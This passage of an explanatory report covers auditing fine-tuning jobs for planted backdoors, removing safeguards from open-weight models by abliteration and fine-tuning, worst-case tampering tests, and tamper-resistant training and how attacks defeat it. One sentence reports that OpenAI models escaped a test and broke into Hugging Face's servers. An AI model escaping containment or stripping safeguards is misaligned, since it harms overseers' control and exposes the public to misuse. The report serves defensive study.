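Neither repair is sure to remove behaviour that appears only after a trigger, because the provider doesn't know what the trigger is. A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Egler and colleagues cite, showed that planted behaviour can persist through later safety training.

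### Auditing the whole job

Since single training examples can look innocent, Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that examines the dataset and the finished model together. They used Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. The agent could read the dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write small programs, and run a standard safety test of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

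The researchers tested it on eight kinds of attack from published studies and five harmless jobs, all of which they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. None of the eight malicious datasets set off ordinary content moderation. The agent audited each job 20 times with each combination of tools. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

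| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard safety test did poorly on its own, which suggests that relying on fixed tests of the finished model is risky. Detection improved a lot when the agent could adapt the test, because it could read the data, guess the form of the attack and check its guess. With all its tools, the agent detected every attack at least some of the time. Another tool had other models summarise the entire dataset in pieces, which led the agent to a small amount of harmful data in a much larger, otherwise harmless file.

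The false-alarm rates are less reliable than the detection rates. Each row is based on 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would produce at most one false alarm about a fifth of the time. The audits also covered only five different harmless jobs, and Egler and colleagues chose some of them to be difficult, including a dataset in Kashmiri and one of insecure code for teaching.

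Some of the false alarms were partly correct. The model trained on Kashmiri did occasionally answer harmful requests, though not very usefully. The agent can find real weaknesses that an honest customer caused by accident, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the provider wants to know. A harder problem is that a skilled enough auditor can jailbreak an ordinary model and then wrongly attribute the harmful answers to the fine-tuning.

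Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, a lead agent read ten separate audits of the same job and could investigate further before giving its own score. Given only the dataset and the ability to question both models, it caught 49.4% of malicious jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. But a provider would have to pay for about ten times as much auditing. Attackers could also write data meant to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it this way and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

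*Introspection Adapters* (2026) gets the fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. The researchers attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model and ask it a fixed list of questions. Another program then condenses the answers into five guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. In a test on nine models trained to answer harmful requests covertly while otherwise behaving normally, the method identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once in seven of the nine models. This is encouraging because the adapter had never seen behaviour of that kind in its own training. But a provider would still have to test each guess on the model, as the auditing agent does, because one alarming guess out of five isn't enough reason to reject a job.

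### Why most flags are wrong

Most customers of a fine-tuning service don't intend to attack it, which limits what any check can achieve. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. A check that catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 100 legitimate ones.

Correct flags: 0.9 × 10 = 9

False flags: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

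Share of flags that are correct: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Only about one in 12 flagged jobs comes from an attacker. A provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop nine attackers, and one more attacker would still get through.

The 90% detection rate in this example is generous. At the auditing agent's rate of 56.2%, with 1% false alarms, the provider would catch five or six of the ten attackers, and about one in 19 flags would identify a real attacker.

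Catching more attackers barely improves the share of flags that are correct. A check that caught all ten attackers would still produce 100 false flags, so only one flag in 11 would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the check flagged 0.1% of honest jobs instead of 1%, there would be about ten false flags to nine correct ones. In the table above, loosening the check from 1% to 5% false alarms raised the agent's detection rate with all tools only from 56.2% to 60.1%. For the provider with 10,000 jobs, that would mean 400 more false flags and, on average, 0.4 more attackers caught.

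A second check on the flagged jobs can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, about eight of the nine real attacks would remain flagged and only one of the 100 false flags would, so nearly 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But real checks share many of their mistakes. For example, a legitimate medical dataset about poisons or a legitimate collection of insecure code will look suspicious to most filters and auditing agents.

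It is therefore better to review a flagged job than to reject it. At an hour per job, one person could read the 109 flagged jobs in about three working weeks, whereas reading all 10,000 would take several years. The reviewer can also ask the customer what the data are for, which no automatic check in the pipeline does.

The provider can also let every flagged job go ahead with a mild remedy, such as adding more safety examples to the training or putting stricter filters on the finished model. An honest customer would then lose a little quality or get a few more refusals, instead of losing the service. If the drawbacks are small enough, the provider can apply the remedy to all 10,000 jobs without knowing which ten are malicious.

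### Which services remain

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used it could no longer start training jobs from 7 May 2026. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will end all new jobs.

OpenAI told developers by email that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because it was seeing fewer uses that required it (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The company attributed this to newer models such as GPT-5.5, which it said follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and wrote that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

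OpenAI is due to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026, because it is retiring their base models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both will leave the API on 14 January 2027. If that date also applies to their fine-tuned versions, a model trained on the last permitted day would be usable for about a week.

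Other companies still offered fine-tuning of hosted models in May 2026. Sawers names Google, which offers it for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon, which does so for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The versions customers can tune change over time. In 2025, the strongest models Murphy and colleagues found available for fine-tuning were Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash on Vertex AI and Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 on an undated page that may no longer be current. All of these are well behind their developers' best models, which limits what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning them.

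Companies can also fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines, and Sawers notes that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect this. In that case the company runs T itself, so the checks in this pipeline apply only if the company adds them.

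## What a developer can and cannot do once weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the safeguards around the model and of its training. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the training data and the prompts, and can read the modified model's unfiltered output. The developer can still influence, but not control, what people do with the model.

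### What ends at release

A developer can publish a filter with a model's weights, and a company that builds a product on the model may want to use it. But the filter works only for people who choose to run it. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable to release but trivial for users to disable.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it loses a host's advantage in catching misuse that unfolds over a long project. A host can find a new jailbreak in its logs and train a filter on it, but the developer of an open-weight model learns of misuse only if somebody reports it.

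Once weights are published, a patch reaches only the people who install it. An attacker on a hosted model has a working jailbreak for a share R / (A + R) of the time, where A is how long the attacker takes to find one and R is how long the provider takes to patch it. The owner of a downloaded copy can refuse every patch, so R has no limit and the share is 100% from the attacker's first success onwards. Most honest users may switch to a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

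The developer also cannot take copies back. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when its distributor stops offering it, but nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing copies they already have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the loss of these options as permanent.

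The same permanence that prevents a developer from recalling a model from criminals is also one of the main attractions of open weights. The institute points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it.

### Licences, platforms and the decision to release

A licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to act against a company that breaks the terms. It is most effective against businesses with a reputation to protect. But the developer can't enforce the terms unless it learns of a breach, and it can't see what happens on a private computer. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

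Platforms that distribute models can do more, because they can remove a file that thousands of people would otherwise find with a search. Hugging Face is the best known. Stokel-Walker (November 2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other models without safeguards remained. He questions how Hugging Face is applying its own content policy to such models, and thinks the question has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

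Rules about harmful models are hard to apply because criminals and security researchers can use the same file. GitHub, a code-sharing platform, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that could be used to develop malware because such code has educational value. The newspaper's May 2026 investigation also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

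A platform that removes a model also stops new downloads only from its own site. People who already have copies can keep them and upload them elsewhere. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the developer of a popular abliteration tool told the American public broadcaster NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case platforms took abliterated models down.

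The developer can also build safeguards into the weights by filtering the pretraining data or using tamper-resistant training. Every copy of the model includes these safeguards, though an attacker can try to undo them.

A developer's most effective control is deciding whether to publish at all. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company withholds a model it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Google said its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch, and called abliteration a known challenge for all open models.

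A developer can also release a model in stages, first through an API and later as published weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes had time to publish a test of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, but that left only four days to act on the results before a release that could not be reversed.

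### How far altered models have spread

The developer of the abliteration tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025 and had downloaded these models 13 million times. Both figures are his own. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's journalists used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

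Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, but he includes models with other labels for missing safeguards, so his figure isn't evidence of growth since May. Both counts probably include models made with the one tool.

The tenfold rise since 2024 may overstate the growth in the number of people altering models. There are now more open-weight models to alter. Abliteration was also new in 2024, and some of the increase may come from people who would previously have used fine-tuning. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre cited by NPR.

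Download counts are even weaker evidence of harm. One person or automated program can download the same file many times, and people may never run a model they download. The claimed total averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but a few popular models could account for most of it. The count can also understate use because it leaves out private copies and models that people alter for themselves.

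Above all, a developer can't tell from a download alone why someone wants the model. Security researchers use models without safeguards to study attacks, and an NCITE scientist told NPR that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. The tool's developer objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Some people who share that view may download an altered model just because they dislike refusals.

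Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal, since these models run on people's own machines. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an AI model without safeguards to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended the abliteration tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that a model provided anything the person couldn't have found elsewhere. The NCITE scientist was less worried about the information the models gave than about how they responded. Some cheerfully encouraged a bomb plot, which he feared could push an isolated person further.

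The evidence is stronger for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People no longer need their own hardware to use an altered model. In September 2026, SC Media summarised a TechCrunch report on a new service that offers open-weight models without safeguards through a website and an API, including a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Its co-founder said the aim was to let defenders model attackers quickly. Customers can add their own moderation, and the company was working on ways to prevent violence, but it did not yet have robust identity checks.

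A service like this makes misuse easier for people without technical skill, but it also brings back a host that could keep logs, filter replies and close accounts. These measures protect the public only if the company chooses to use them, and its customers came to avoid refusals.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer can't rely on refusals after release, so it needs to know what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight releases by testing how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker will change the model first, so these tests don't measure the harm the modified model could do.

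*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che and colleagues, proposes evaluating models by tampering with them. The tester fine-tunes or edits the model and uses the most harmful result to estimate what an attacker could achieve. In experiments on 65 models, fine-tuning nearly always worked at least as well as prompts, so testing with prompts alone would usually have produced too low an estimate.

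Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, turned the idea into a number. They multiply a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and compare the result before and after removing the safeguards:

effective capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective capability after removal − effective capability before

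Suppose that a small model answers 45% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that each complies with 10% of dangerous requests before its safeguards are removed and 90% afterwards. The small model's gap is 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.36, and the large model's is 0.80 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64. Both models refuse dangerous requests equally often at release, but removing the safeguards leads to a larger increase in correct answers to those requests from the large model.

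The FAR.AI team found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by abliteration or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Larger models contained more knowledge of hazardous biology, and the gap widened with size.

A small safety gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. If a developer releases the large model in the example with no refusal training, it complies with 90% of requests before and after, so its safety gap is zero. Its effective capability is still 0.72, which matters more than the gap when deciding whether to release it. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions, so their figure is a better indication of what a model knows than of whether it could guide somebody through a real project.

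### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but a well-funded attacker might also train it to do more. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this before the company published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful answers.

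The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version, which had access to a web browser, on specialist biology data, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

Tests of the released version can understate what a model can do after further training. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

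The main comparison was with a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model from the same year, that did not refuse requests. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The trained gpt-oss also scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 on these tests, even when R1 had a browser.

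The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team found that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early.

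An attacker can also keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

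They chose o3 partly because OpenAI had judged it to be below its "High" risk threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. A weaker model should therefore be below the threshold too. This is a reasonable argument about capability, but equal scores wouldn't mean equal risk, because anyone who wanted o3's help had to get past OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly, and the company could withdraw o3 if its judgement proved wrong.

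The test may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The team say that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed. But few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or staff.

A worst-case test can go out of date quickly because each new model needs its own test. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

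The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 had a narrower aim. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well the model could hack while Moonshot was still hosting it. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so removing refusals would probably have added little, as with gpt-oss. But UK AISI and CAISI did not report results for a version with extra training in hacking, which a worst-case test would require.

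### Marginal and absolute risk

Much of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss concerned marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is hard to estimate because it depends on what attackers would otherwise have used. Wallace and colleagues approximated it by testing three other open-weight models, but did not give those models the same worst-case training. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the comparison suggests.

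Small increases can still add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a hypothetical scale of dangerous ability, 60 is unacceptable, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the current best. If each new release adds 2 points, every release is allowed, and the tenth reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

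An absolute limit is less useful once any developer has published a model above it. Withholding a similar model then prevents little further harm, and the developer who withholds it loses the benefits of publishing.

### How far open models lag behind

The argument about marginal risk also depends on how soon open models catch up with hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests, on which the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate for general ability and a later one for hacking. The table shows these alongside UK AISI's estimates.

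| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests and models, so they can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance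 from the open models, so their true lag is probably a little shorter.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if hosted models have just improved sharply. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In the test that July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given a way in, though the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

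If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match the April models between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict this. But it treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards once it ends.

Open models may also be cheaper. The institute calculates that, at list prices, a long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

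### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American systems. On 24 July, technology companies defended open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories when Anthropic responded three days later and more than 270 by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

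The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose banning open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and partly because more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

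Evidence supports both the defensive and the research value of open weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that when Hugging Face investigated, a commercial model's safeguards blocked the company's work, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. A host could avoid this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but only if it had approved them before the emergency. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close in capability to the leading ones.

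In Anthropic's reply, chief executive Dario Amodei denies that the company ever advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He also argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them.

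He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He fears a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software defenders can often respond faster, but they also face delays. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A hosted model might be used the same way, but its provider would have a chance to notice.

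Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and open models undercut them. Amodei acknowledges the accusation that he wants to protect his business. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people need to run open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell hosted models.

The practical disagreement is about when a government should step in. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions on open models. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A government could wait for evidence of harm before ordering changes to a hosted model, but by then it would be too late to change a model whose weights had been published, which is a good reason to test first. But the tests are imperfect,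 as OpenAI's study showed, and a cautious regulator could block a useful model because of a risk that never materialises.

Testing would also have to cover every country whose developers publish capable models. Amodei accepts that this includes China and thinks limited cooperation is possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too.

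## Training models to resist later modification

Much of the dispute over open weights would fade if a model's safeguards could survive later changes to its weights, which is the aim of tamper-resistant training. Before release, the developer trains the model further so that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes becomes slow, expensive or useless.

### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary refusal training penalises a model for the harmful answers it gives now. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, penalises it for the harm it could do after an attack. If A(w) stands for the weights that an attack A produces from w, the training minimises

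λ₁ × (average over attacks A of L_harm(A(w))) + λ₂ × L_keep(w)

L_harm measures how much harm remains possible after the attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. L_keep protects general ability:

L_keep(w) = L_text(w) + |h(w) − h(w₀)|²

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting ordinary text badly. The squared term measures how far the model's activations on ordinary text, h(w), have moved from their values before this training, h(w₀).

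In each round, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker might, for 64 steps, each of which updates the weights using a small batch of examples. The program then measures the harm left in the attacked copy, calculates a small change to the copy's weights that would reduce it, and applies that change to the original weights. This is an approximation, because a change that helps the attacked weights may not help the original ones in the same way. An exact calculation would have to trace how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting weights, which may not be feasible for a large model.

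The choice of L_harm matters a great deal. An obvious option is to reward the defender whenever the attacker's own training loss goes up. When the team tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss soar for the first few steps and then let it fall back, so an attacker who kept going would hardly have noticed. For hazardous knowledge, the team rewarded entropy instead:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

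Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, which means it is guessing. With a reward for high entropy, the simulated attacks eventually stopped making progress at any point in their run. For refusals, L_harm measures whether the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge closely related to weapons work. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for making a model forget a subject.

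| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge (MMLU), without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR kept most of its effect under attack, while RMU lost nearly all of its effect. TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Some attacks still worked against it, particularly low-rank fine-tuning and attacks with learning rates unlike those in the simulations (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The team had added attacks to the test as they found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR. This made the test harder than most, but it also means they developed TAR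 partly against the same test they used to evaluate it.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) takes a different approach, called SEAM. The developer accepts that an attacker will fine-tune the model and arranges for this to damage the model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the training objective as

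L = −log(L_harmful) + cos(g_harmful, g_ordinary) + λ × L_refusal

L_harmful is the penalty for predicting a harmful answer badly, so the first term pushes the model away from such answers. L_refusal is the same kind of penalty for refusals, and it keeps the model stable. The middle term, which is the distinctive one, compares the gradients g_harmful and g_ordinary. These are the weight changes that would raise the loss on harmful and on ordinary text. Training pushes their cosine towards −1, where they would point in opposite directions.

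A short calculation shows why a negative cosine hurts the attacker. Fine-tuning on harmful text moves the weights a small distance against g_harmful. If η is the learning rate, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

−η × |g_harmful| × |g_ordinary| × cos(g_harmful, g_ordinary)

If η is 0.01, both gradients have length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, each step raises the ordinary loss by 0.02. After 100 such steps, the loss has risen by 2, and the probability the model gives the correct next word has fallen, on average, by a factor of about seven. The attacker's model would comply with every request but would be capable of very little.

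The calculation holds only near the released weights. As an attack moves the weights, both gradients change, and they may stop pointing in opposite directions. The SEAM paper tests several attacks that take the defence into account, but it leaves attacks that pursue a harmful task while also protecting general ability to later research. This is a large omission, since a competent attacker cares about both.

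### Disrupting the activations

Circuit breakers and representation noising both change how a model processes harmful requests internally. A circuit breaker trains the model until its activations on a harmful input, h(x), are perpendicular to the ones it had before, h₀(x):

cos(h(x), h₀(x)) ≈ 0

One method changes a model's internal activations on harmful text. The later layers were trained on the old activations, so they no longer receive the information needed to write a harmful answer. Another method, representation noising, trains the activations on harmful text to look like random noise. Both changes should reach deeper than ordinary refusal training, which mostly alters the opening words of a reply.

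In the TAR team's tests, neither circuit breakers nor representation noising withstood fine-tuning. After the same five attacks, a model with circuit breakers answered 84.8% of harmful requests, more than the 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. A model with representation noising answered 74.5%, though it was the older Llama 2. Circuit breakers had barely affected conversation quality, which stayed at 8.0. This fits a pattern across these methods, in which the defences that degrade the model least also protect it least.

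### How the early claims fared

Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but that in tests by other teams, the best result was resistance to only several hundred steps. Some of this gap may come from the difference in units. At eight examples per step, 500 steps use 4,000 examples, so a claim of "thousands" and a finding of "several hundred" could describe the same run. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which may exaggerate how far off the early claims were. The paper on TAR claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

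Independent tests still found weaknesses. According to Casper and colleagues, a December 2024 study by Qi, Wei and others of how durable open-weight safeguards are found that results depend heavily on the attacker's training settings, and that defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's knowledge and fluency considerably. Kuo and colleagues cite the same study, and a later one by Zhang, as evidence that simple variations on a fine-tuning attack are enough to break such safeguards.

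*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the settings matter. The researchers took versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treated with various methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology, and counted the training steps needed to bring accuracy above 60%. They repeated this at five learning rates, three of which appear in the table.

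| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the second-lowest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Representation noising | 33% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR and representation noising both held for more than 500 steps, but testing only that rate would overstate their protection. At the next rate up, representation noising delayed the attacker by ten steps. TAR did better, multiplying the number of steps the attacker needed by about four at that rate and by between six and seven at the highest. A few dozen extra steps still take very little time, and an attacker who gets a poor result at one learning rate can try another.

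### Nine attacks on 21 models

Defences were hard to compare from results like these because each paper chose its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all the same way, using nine attacks. Two fine-tune on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Three fine-tune on openly harmful data, one of them in several languages, and another three combine harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. The last disturbs the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights.

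For each of the 21 models and each attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 runs. Even when the loss in MMLU-Pro performance was limited to a tenth, every model's worst StrongREJECT score was above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's tendency to be helpful against its training to refuse was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning scored nearly as high, averaging 0.82 when it adjusted every weight and 0.81 when it was low-rank. The attack on activations did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

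The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by the defences' developers. Only two showed any improvement. One, CRL, extends circuit breakers. It reduced average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it might help against accidental damage to safeguards, but average harm after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. The other, TAR, cut worst-case harm by 0.12, to about 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest.

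That is a much larger loss than the 10.6 points on MMLU that the TAR team had reported, though MMLU-Pro is a harder test. A developer willing to give up so much ability could instead publish a smaller model, whose properties it would understand better.

The team also trained seven defences themselves, using the original papers' settings, and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. One of them, Booster, trains a model against simulated attacks, as TAR does, to weaken the effect of harmful updates. Booster and three others left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two more, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and average harm after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

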